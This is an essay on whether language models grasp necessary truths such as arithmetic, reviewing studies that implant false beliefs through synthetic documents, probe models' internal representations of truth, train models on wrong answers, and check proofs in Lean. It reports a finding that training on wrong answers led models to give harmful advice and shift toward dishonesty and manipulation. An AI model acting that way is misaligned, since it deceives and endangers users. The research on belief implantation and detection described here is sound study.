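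The debates may have been an easier test than they sound. In the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues reproduce, the opposing model's main argument was that such a narrow vote could hardly have had such immediate legal effects. This was a poor reason to change an answer, because a narrow vote can have immediate effects.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model designed to reason before it answers, and used instructions and fixed budgets to vary how long it reasoned. Its final answers hardly changed, and it switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it stated that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. However, the test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that, and newer models can reason usefully for much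 longer. Also, none of the six claims was about gravity or arithmetic.

The model with the false law of gravity used the cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The request revealed that the text contained an error, but the Kansas model had the same hint and still missed its error, so the gravity model must have kept something of the correct law.

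*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the concern that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role when it asserts their claim, or may assert it only in some contexts. Checking whether the model believes the claim is then as hard as checking any other belief of a language model.

Logic does not require gravity to weaken with the square of the distance, so the gravity model cannot have retained part of a reason why the true law must hold. If gravity weakened with the cube, the time a planet takes to complete a circular orbit would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 5.2² = 27 of ours. Under the real law the exponent is 1.5, which gives the 11.9 years that astronomers observe. A model that had learned the length of Jupiter's year could therefore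 refute the cube law in two lines, but the refutation would depend on an observation, because a world where Jupiter takes 27 years to orbit the Sun involves no contradiction.

### Probing for the claim inside the network

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to check whether the network represented the claims as true. They trained a standard probe on 200 questions about which category something belongs to, such as whether a name refers to a company or a plant. They then applied it to the implanted claims and the truths those claims contradicted.

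The probe classed the implanted falsehood as true and the original truth as false for most claims, with the most egregious claims as the main exceptions. But it gave similar readings for prompted models, which often abandoned their claims under pressure. Since a few sentences of instruction can reverse the probe's reading, that reading is weak evidence that a model has lost the old fact.

An adversarial probe is a stricter test because it searches for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and left 20 other subjects unchanged. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they could not distinguish any of the claims about later events, or three of the five about earlier events, from genuine knowledge.

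A probe can tell two groups of statements apart without the model treating one group as false. Slocum and colleagues examined what an adversarial probe had detected and found signs of falsehood, but also of hypothetical scenarios and of how normal something is. Their synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected that the documents presented the claims as surprising.

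### Whether the models weighed the documents as evidence

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models learn less from documents they have reason to distrust. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed what was false in the document. Both notices reduced how well models learned the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice.

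Models also learned the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all.

The argument from retraining depends on the network having weighed the contrary examples as evidence. In these results, the quality of the evidence had almost no influence on what the models learned, except when they already found the claim very implausible. For the plausible claims, training seems to have acted more like the geometer's stroke than like her page of bad measurements.

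One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the models no longer asserted the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the models play a role but not how they ordinarily answer.

The researchers also presented contrary material in the input, without further training. When they pointed out that a trained model's claim conflicted with other facts, the model usually kept the claim and reconciled it with those facts, often vaguely. But when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the model's belief in the claim fell sharply. A similar search result supporting the falsehood had a comparable effect on the original model's belief in the truth.

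Reasoning alone cannot settle how Kansas voted, so it is often sensible to defer to a detailed report on that question, but this would be a poor way to decide a sum. Someone who understands a proof should give more weight to a contradiction in her own beliefs than to a conflicting web page. These models gave more weight to the web page. They might respond differently to a contradiction in arithmetic, which is harder to explain away in vague terms.

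### Wrong answers to school problems

The second experiment is closer to mathematics. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematical word problems and to questions about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it worse each time. Another model rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For example, an answer at the lowest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

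One of the word problems asks for 90% of a maximum score that is half of 240. The correct answer is 108. These are sample solutions from three levels, which a smaller Qwen model wrote:

- At the lowest level, the solution correctly halves 240 to get 120 but gives 90% of it as 110.
- At the middle level, it takes the maximum to be 360 and correctly works out that 90% of this is 324.
- At the highest level, it doubles 240 to get 480 and then multiplies by 0.5 to get 240.

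The worst of these solutions doubles a number it should have halved and uses the wrong percentage, but its multiplications are correct (480 × 0.5 is 240). Scattered mistakes like these don't form an alternative arithmetic that a model could learn in place of ours, so they mainly teach it to give wrong answers.

After training, the researchers tested the model on new questions. When it wrote its own answers, they were about as wrong as those it had trained on. But when it had to choose between the true answer and one from each of the five levels, it still gave the true answer a higher probability. The researchers rotated the order of the options so that no answer could benefit from its position.

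The third measure was how often a truth probe ranked a true statement above a false one. A perfect probe would do this every time and a useless one half the time. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe distinguished answers of that kind from true ones. This result differed from both of the other measures, in which the model favoured the false answers when writing and the true ones when choosing.

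The choices show that the training masked at least some of the model's arithmetic without removing it, although the written answers alone would suggest that the arithmetic was lost. Scores on a broad knowledge test also changed little, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

As an alarming side effect, the training made models more likely to give misaligned answers, roughly those that expressed harmful intentions or gave harmful advice. The researchers measured this with open-ended questions unrelated to the training. For models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. The other three subjects showed the same trend. In all four, the lower the probability the original model had assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned the trained model became.

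Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. Their evidence is correlational, and other explanations are possible. They also measured shifts towards dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulation in the model's internal activity, so the model may have learned to play a character who gives wrong answers. On either explanation, the model did not simply come to represent the wrong answers as true. Someone who sincerely came to think that 90% of 120 is 110 would have no reason to start giving harmful advice.

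### One fact taught in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then studied 12 single facts that the original model had clearly learned, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. They had the model answer 120 questions about each fact under two instructions. One, the bare instruction, told it to answer incorrectly, based on a stated false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. The other described a world where the claim was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. The researchers then removed the instructions and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of questions and answers.

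Both kinds of training got the model to state the falsehood. To measure how much of the old fact was left, the researchers took the truth probe's average score for the true statements, subtracted its average for the false ones, and divided by how much its scores usually vary. If the averages were 2.0 and 0.8 and the usual variation was 0.4, the result would be 3, meaning the true statements scored well above the false ones. A negative result means the false statements scored higher.

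After training on answers from the bare instruction, models in which the truth had stayed further ahead of the false version gave more misaligned answers. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent story left the false version ahead for most facts and produced less misalignment than the bare instruction for 11 of the 12 facts.

The models trained from a story seem to have adopted the claim more fully, while those trained from a bare instruction still represented the truth but stated the falsehood anyway. It is less certain that the story's coherence caused this difference, because the claim was described as false in the bare instruction and as true in the story, which could have affected the tone of the answers. A classifier that only counted words told the two sets of answers apart with 89% accuracy.

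The paper discusses facts about politics, biology, geography and the like, and we can imagine any of them having been different. For example, Remain could have won the Brexit referendum. No one can describe a world where 90% of 120 is 110 as completely as a world where Remain won.

### A false rule of algebra

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, came closer to teaching a rival mathematics. He trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. For multiplying out brackets, the false rule was:

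a(b + c) = ab + c

The false rule multiplies only the first term in the parentheses by the number outside, so it expands 3(2x + 5) to 6x + 5. The correct rule multiplies both terms, which gives 6x + 15.

Comparing the correct solution with only one particular error would be misleading. Suppose half of the solutions to a type of problem are correct and the other half are spread evenly over four different errors. A model that just copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125, so it would prefer the correct solution to any single error by four to one without favouring the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore calculated the correct solution's share of the combined probability of the correct solution and every error that could have occurred. For a model that only copies these frequencies, this share is 50%.

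In models with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they followed one rule. So the models modestly favored correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent false rule. Models with about 400 million weights showed the same contrast. When asked to solve problems themselves, the 86-million-weight models got 53% right after training with random errors and 36% after training with the false rules.

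Krestnikov also tried this with facts about the world. He changed names throughout copies of Wikipedia paragraphs, always replacing France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo, and trained models on an equal mixture of changed and original text. The models preferred the original version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of cases. They did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood in either experiment, although the rule for brackets is necessary and the location of Paris is not.

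These models learned the true and false rules together, so the experiment does not show how a model that already had the true rule would respond to the false one. But it does suggest that nothing in the usual training method favours necessary truths as such.

The false rule is consistent only in the sense that the wrong solutions always apply it. If x is 1, the rule makes 3(2x + 5) equal to 6 + 5 = 11. Swapping the terms in the brackets gives 3(5 + 2x), which the rule turns into 15 + 2 = 17. Adding the terms in the brackets first gives 3 × 7 = 21. Comparing these results would show that something was wrong, but a model can predict the next token in each solution without comparing them.

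### Repetition and connection

Training on false sums might do little to change a model's arithmetic because correct sums were so common in the data it first learned from, or because false ones would conflict with so much else it has learned. The second explanation is roughly how Quine explained our own attachment to arithmetic.

Repetition has an effect. Slocum and colleagues found that claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that egregious claims gained the most from additional documents beyond that. Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions in their training data used the false rules, and in 90% when 80% did. These comparisons are fair because each problem had only one possible false solution.

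Repeating the same texts is less effective than adding new ones. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, so the model saw each one about 20 times. This made little difference for the plausible claims, but for an egregious claim about how programmers review code, the share of answers that fitted the claim fell from 80% to 50%.

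The researchers also compared 40,000 varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of a single description. The paraphrases worked about as well when someone asked the model about the claim directly. But the varied documents were much better at getting the model to use the claim in tasks like programming the oven, presumably because they linked it to many other subjects.

Those results concern how a new claim takes hold. It is harder to establish whether a true claim's connections to other claims also make it harder to replace. Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well which claims would be difficult to implant from the probability the model had assigned them beforehand. But this doesn't show whether connections are responsible, because a model might assign 2 + 2 = 5 a low probability either because it has seen the right answer so often or because the wrong one conflicts with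 so much else it has learned.

The cake and gravity claims hint that a truth may be better protected by its connections to other facts than by repetition. Many recipes give an oven temperature near 350°F, but little else depends on it. The law of gravity probably comes up less often, but the orbits of the planets, the tides and the paths of spacecraft all depend on it. The model trained on a false law of gravity could recognise that law as false, whereas the reasoning model considered the usual baking temperature and rejected it. But these were different models given different tests, so a fair comparison would use the same test for both claims.

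Krestnikov's most direct evidence for connection comes from adding cross-checks to the training data, so that the answer to one kind of problem had to fit the answer to another. The true and false rules were still equally common. Adding the cross-checks raised the share of comparisons in which his smallest models preferred the correct solution from 47% to 71%. In models with 86 million weights, the figure rose from 51% to 61%. He did not measure the correct solution's share of the total in this experiment, and simple comparisons can exaggerate a preference for the truth.

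He also found a false rule that did do worse than the truth at every size he tested. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The correct solution's share was 56% in the largest of these models, although there was only one false alternative. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The correct steps around the false one may have made it less likely, but he hasn't tested that idea.

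Even if connections protect a model's arithmetic, that protection falls short of seeing that a sum must hold. A detailed enough story can also connect false claims to each other, and such stories helped the false accounts of the referendum and of Kansas take hold. A conspiracy theory can be hard to dislodge for the same reason.

Arithmetic is different because nobody can make a false sum consistent with all the others. Suppose a trainer wants a model to accept that 2 + 2 = 5, and rewrites the neighbouring sums to match. Since 2 + 2 is one more than 2 + 1, she has to teach either that 2 + 1 is not 3 or that 3 + 1 = 5. If she teaches that 3 + 1 = 5 and changes every other sum to match, the model will only have learned ordinary arithmetic with different numerals. If she stops partway, her documents will contradict each other.

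A model trained to give a false answer to 2 + 2 could find the contradiction without any new data if it could reason from 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4 to the right answer. To test whether a model does this, a researcher could implant a false sum in one copy and a false baking temperature in another, using the same number of documents for each, and then give both copies time to reason. Reasoning alone cannot reveal what temperature bakers use, so if only the copy with the false sum corrected itself, that would be evidence that it was using the connections between sums as reasons.

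## Systems that can prove the rule they follow

A system that can write proofs could show why a false sum has to be false, as well as detect that it conflicts with neighbouring sums. By late 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures, and a computer program had checked the proofs, so the early criticism that trained networks proved nothing no longer holds. Still, a system that can prove a rule may follow it for some reason other than the proof, and training can change the weights that its ability to prove anything depends on.

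### What the critics required

In 2018 Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued with three colleagues that machine learning is not real learning. Their standard came from school. Information Age quotes their example of a student who tells a parent that she has learned the factorial function, which multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to n (so 4! is 24). The parent asks whether she really has, and tests her. Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, gives the conditions that they set for really learning a function f on the whole numbers:

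1. The learner understands the formal definition of f.
2. The learner can produce f(x) for every whole number x.
3. The learner can prove that these answers are correct.

Nobody meets the second condition if it is taken literally, since the factorial of a million alone has more than five million digits. It must mean that the learner has a method that would work for any number, given enough time and paper. The first condition uses the word "understands", which is what the dispute is about, so the outcome depended mostly on the third condition. A network that had learned factorials from examples could output 24 for 4 but had no proof to offer.

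Kodelja replied that this shows only that machines lack the highest form of human learning. Almost nobody denies that animals learn, even though they do not construct proofs. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) goes further, arguing that a machine learns a function when it successfully computes it.

In 2024, Steven Stolz, Ali Lucas Winterburn and Edward Palmer compared language models with Plato's account of knowledge. On their reading, people know things by recollecting the Forms, the perfect patterns that particular things imitate, and by actively judging what is true, unlike jurors who let a clever speech sway them. They concluded that language models do neither, because a model has no soul that could recollect the Forms and it predicts words instead of judging. They also cited models' factual errors and their trouble with reversing simple facts. For example, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's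 parent but often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent.

The missing proofs, the factual errors and the trouble with reversals were limitations of the systems of the time. No engineering could supply a soul that remembers the Forms, but few people now think that human mathematicians have one either. The remaining requirement is that a learner get things right through its own understanding, and a system does not automatically meet it by scoring better on a test.

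### What a proof checker establishes

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results by its AI models, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which we colour many points subject to constraints. Each constraint links two points, and for any colour of one it allows exactly one colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every constraint, we can find it easily by trying each colour for one point and letting the constraints determine the rest. The problem is much harder if even the best colouring breaks a few constraints. Roughly, the conjecture is that even a poor approximation can then be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

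Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her and had never doubted it was true. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some crazy recursive construction". But the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs.

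Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone, usually a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The idea is about a century old. According to Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, the German mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". The last steps of such a list might be:

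1. 3 and 5 are odd.
2. If 3 and 5 are odd, then 3 + 5 is even.
3. 3 + 5 is even.

A checker accepts the third line because the second has the form "if [first line], then [third line]". It would accept the same pattern whatever the lines were about. Lean's logic is more elaborate, but its small core program, the kernel, also checks each step by its form.

A kernel can check far more than a person can read. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and the models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Kodelja quotes a later definition by Bringsjord and a colleague on which knowledge requires a "surveyable" justification, one that somebody can take in. Nobody can take in 17.4 million lines,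 and the kernel checks them only one step at a time.

The certificate establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

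A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a similar statement using a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. The statement is true, and six kernel checks correctly accepted its proof, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis examined, only 6 equals 3 + 3.

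A formal proof can also use a different argument from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that they don't correspond. The formal proof is enough to establish the theorem, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem holds is reading a different argument from the one the kernel checked.

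Kernels can have bugs too, and de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to get past them all. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked that proof. A checker is "fixed" only in the sense that training a model doesn't alter it, since engineers still change it when they find an error.

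### Proving a rule and following it

A model might prove that a + b equals b + a and still give different answers to 347 + 58 and 58 + 347, because nothing forces it to use the proof when it adds. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on sums of two whole numbers of up to 20 digits. They also replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, so that 7 might become Y. This doesn't change how addition works, but accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 98.9% to 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Some smaller models got one order of a sum right and the other wrong in about a fifth of 50,000 pairs.

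The symbol test is hard for people too. Someone who adds fluently would have to translate each symbol into a digit, add, and translate back. She would make mistakes doing this in her head but would manage on paper. Models that reason at length before answering can also write out intermediate steps, and their accuracy fell less with symbols. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, added the digits within each column correctly 74% of the time in ordinary notation and less than 1% of the time in symbols. A version trained on long reasoning scored 69% and 43%.

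Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 89% and 20% on the same measure, is the newest model in these tests. It came out well over a year before the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so the results don't show how the systems that write such proofs would do. But there is newer evidence that models can learn arithmetic in pieces. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models learning to multiply long numbers soon get the first and last digits right but struggle with the middle ones. The last digit of 4,817 × 2,395 depends only on 7 × 5, whereas a middle digit depends on many more digits. A model that learns the easy dependencies first can seem to know how to multiply well before it does.

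Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on sums written in symbols. Its accuracy on those sums rose from 0.6% to 31%, but its accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 83% to zero. The model may only have started answering everything in symbols, which would mask its ability to do ordinary sums rather than erase it. Either way, it did not treat the two notations as two ways of writing the same sum.

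### Three ways to answer a question

Suppose someone asks a system whether 3 + 5 is even. It could answer directly from its weights, as the one-weight network in the first section did. It could write out the two-line proof about odd numbers every time and base its answer on that. Or it could send its proof to a checker and answer only if the checker accepts it.

Five false labels changed the one-weight network's answer. Their effect on a system that writes proofs is harder to predict. The system might write the correct proof and then contradict it, stop writing proofs, or write a faulty proof that ends with "odd". It writes proofs one token at a time, as it writes everything else, so its ability to write them is in the weights, and training can damage it. Unlike a bare answer, a faulty proof contains a faulty step that a reader can find.

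A sound checker accepts only what follows from its axioms. If it is separate from the system being trained, no amount of training on false sums would make it accept a proof that 3 + 5 is odd. If training ruins the system's ability to write proofs, the checker rejects them, and the system has no checked answer instead of a false one. This is better than freezing the weights or penalising changes to them, which protect false rules too.

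But the system has to use the checker. We can add this choice to the one-weight network. Let it consult a perfect checker with probability r, and otherwise answer "even" directly with probability p. It answers "odd" only if it skips the checker and also gets the direct answer wrong, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − p). When a false label calls for "odd", the loss is:

−log[(1 − r)(1 − p)] = −log(1 − r) − log(1 − p)

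If r and p each depend on their own weight in the same way as before, a false label lowers both weights exactly as it lowered the single one. With both weights at 4, the network answers "even" with probability 0.9997. Five false labels lower both weights to −0.19, and the network then consults the checker 45% of the time and answers "even" with probability 0.70. After ten false labels, it consults the checker 16% of the time and answers "even" with probability 0.29. Training has made the network consult the checker less, although the checker has made no mistakes.

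An engineer could prevent this by having a program outside the network always run the check. But the network would still have to translate the question into a formal statement, and training could corrupt that step. For example, if asked about 3 + 5, the network might submit a valid proof that 3 + 4 is odd.

### The Tortoise and the checker

In his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Lewis Carroll explained why a written proof is never quite enough to make someone accept its conclusion. Achilles presents an argument from Euclid: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, so those sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles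 write this down as a third premise. He still doesn't accept the conclusion, because he hasn't yet granted that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles adds that as well, but the Tortoise can make the same objection to each new premise, and months later Achilles is still writing them down.

The Tortoise has all the premises he needs but doesn't draw the conclusion from them. If he were given another premise, he would still have to take that step. In the short proof that 3 + 5 is even, the second line already connects the first to the third. A pupil who can't see that the third line follows would gain nothing from a fourth line stating that it does.

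Similarly, when Yan and colleagues put the rules of addition into their prompts along with examples, accuracy generally fell, and one Qwen model's fell by 29%. A system benefits from a written rule only if it can already apply that rule.

A checker avoids the Tortoise's regress because its program carries out the step. Hilbert's definition lets us write B after A and "if A, then B", and this permission is not itself a line in the proof. But carrying out a step is different from seeing that it is right. A programmer could just as easily write a checker that goes from B and "if A, then B" to A. That is a fallacy, since rain wets the grass but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained. The program would still run just as smoothly.

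Carroll's point applies to people too. A pupil following the proof about odd numbers can give a reason for many of its steps, but if she also had to justify relying on each reason, she would never finish. At some point she just draws the conclusion. So a critic can't fault a machine merely for taking some steps without a stated justification.

### Working out a lost rule again

Someone who understands a subject can often rebuild a result she has forgotten, as the boy who forgot seven times nine could work it out from ten sevens. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2020) describes gaining knowledge purely by inference as learning "from nothing". If a model could rebuild a rule this way after training had removed it, its knowledge of the rule would not depend on memory alone.

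In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 well-known algorithms, or step-by-step methods for solving a type of problem. One was Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, we divide 48 by 18 and get a remainder of 12, then divide 18 by 12 and get a remainder of 6. Since 6 divides 12 exactly, the answer is 6. The method works because any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the remainder. A person who understands division could discover this without a teacher.

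The researchers took three models with between 4 and 12 billion weights. For each algorithm, they trained the model with rewards for answers that were readable but revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, the models revealed nothing in at least 90% of test questions on average. Then they set programming problems that needed the algorithm, without naming it, and let the model run code and revise its failed attempts. An attempt succeeded if the final program passed a set of tests fast enough. These are some of the success rates without hints, each from 128 attempts:

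| Algorithm | Purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Largest sum of neighbouring entries in a list | 96% | 83% | 98% |
| Dijkstra | Shortest route through a network | 56% | 9% | 88% |
| Euclid | Largest common divisor | 38% | 2% | 38% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finding a phrase in a text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strassen | Fast multiplication of number grids | 0% | 0% | 0% |

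The models did best on simple algorithms, and nine of the 20 were not recovered by any model. The two models trained to reason at length succeeded in 30% and 35% of attempts overall, and the third in 7%. With step-by-step hints, the averages rose to about 73% for both reasoning models and 47% for the third, so the training had not simply destroyed the models' ability to program.

The successes are weaker evidence than they look. The training may have only masked an algorithm, so a model that "reinvented" it may have remembered it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete removal, and so treat the success rates as rough upper limits on what these models could invent. They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and only preventing the models from writing an algorithm's name. This too lowered success substantially, which suggests that the models had relied partly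 on recognising a familiar method. A model can also pass the tests without understanding why its program works.

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed a stricter test but didn't carry it out. A researcher would remove a theorem, its proofs, its paraphrases and the intermediate results that lead to it, then ask the model to prove the theorem again in Lean from permitted axioms. The removal would be difficult. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the removal of a fact "superficial" if the model can still deduce it from other facts it has kept. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) cites several studies in which erased facts survived in this way.

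People who want a model to forget private information consider this a failure, but we would hope to see it for a rule of arithmetic. To remove everything that implies 2 + 2 = 4, a researcher would have to remove addition itself. By contrast, a model that had lost every record of the Kansas referendum could not work out the result.

Zhao and colleagues removed algorithms without replacing them with false ones, and a false rule might be harder to overcome than a missing one. Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly affected the false beliefs they had implanted, but reasoning alone could not have refuted any of the claims in that test.

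### Whether the system sees that the rule must hold

A defender of these systems can argue that a good one could prove a rule, apply it to new cases, find the bad step in a false proof, and perhaps work the rule out again after losing it. Teachers look for the same signs in a pupil because they can't observe her insight directly. The defender can also cite Carroll's dialogue. If a system takes each step correctly and rejects the fallacies that resemble it, it is hard to say what else the pupil does when she "sees" that a conclusion follows.

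A critic can answer that the system has to give its answer *because of* the proof. Yan and colleagues' models added in ways that broke a law of addition, and OpenAI's written argument about fluids was not the one in its formal proof. A system could likewise reach its answer without using the proof it gives. People do this too when they think of a justification only after making up their minds, and we don't say they saw the reason first.

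The critic can add that a system that needs Lean to tell its good proofs from its bad ones has not seen for itself that the good ones work. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a similar point about people in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know them until he has convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis: a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon becomes convinced there can't be one.

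The critic has the better case on the Unique Games Conjecture. The certificate gives Moshkovitz an excellent reason to believe that the conjecture must be true, but she still has to find out why. The kernel checked every step, but it would have checked any other proof the same way.

The rule about odd numbers is different, because its proof is short enough for a model to write and examine without a checker. The best test would be to vary the question, as Socrates recommended for Meno's slave. One variation uses numbers that are one more than a multiple of three, such as 4, 7 and 10. Two of them never add up to a multiple of three, but three of them always do, because each leaves a remainder of one and the three remainders add up to three. A pupil who sees why two odd numbers make an even number can work this out without trying any examples. If a model can do the same, and its answers change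 when the reason no longer applies, it has about as good a claim as the pupil to have seen why the rule must hold.
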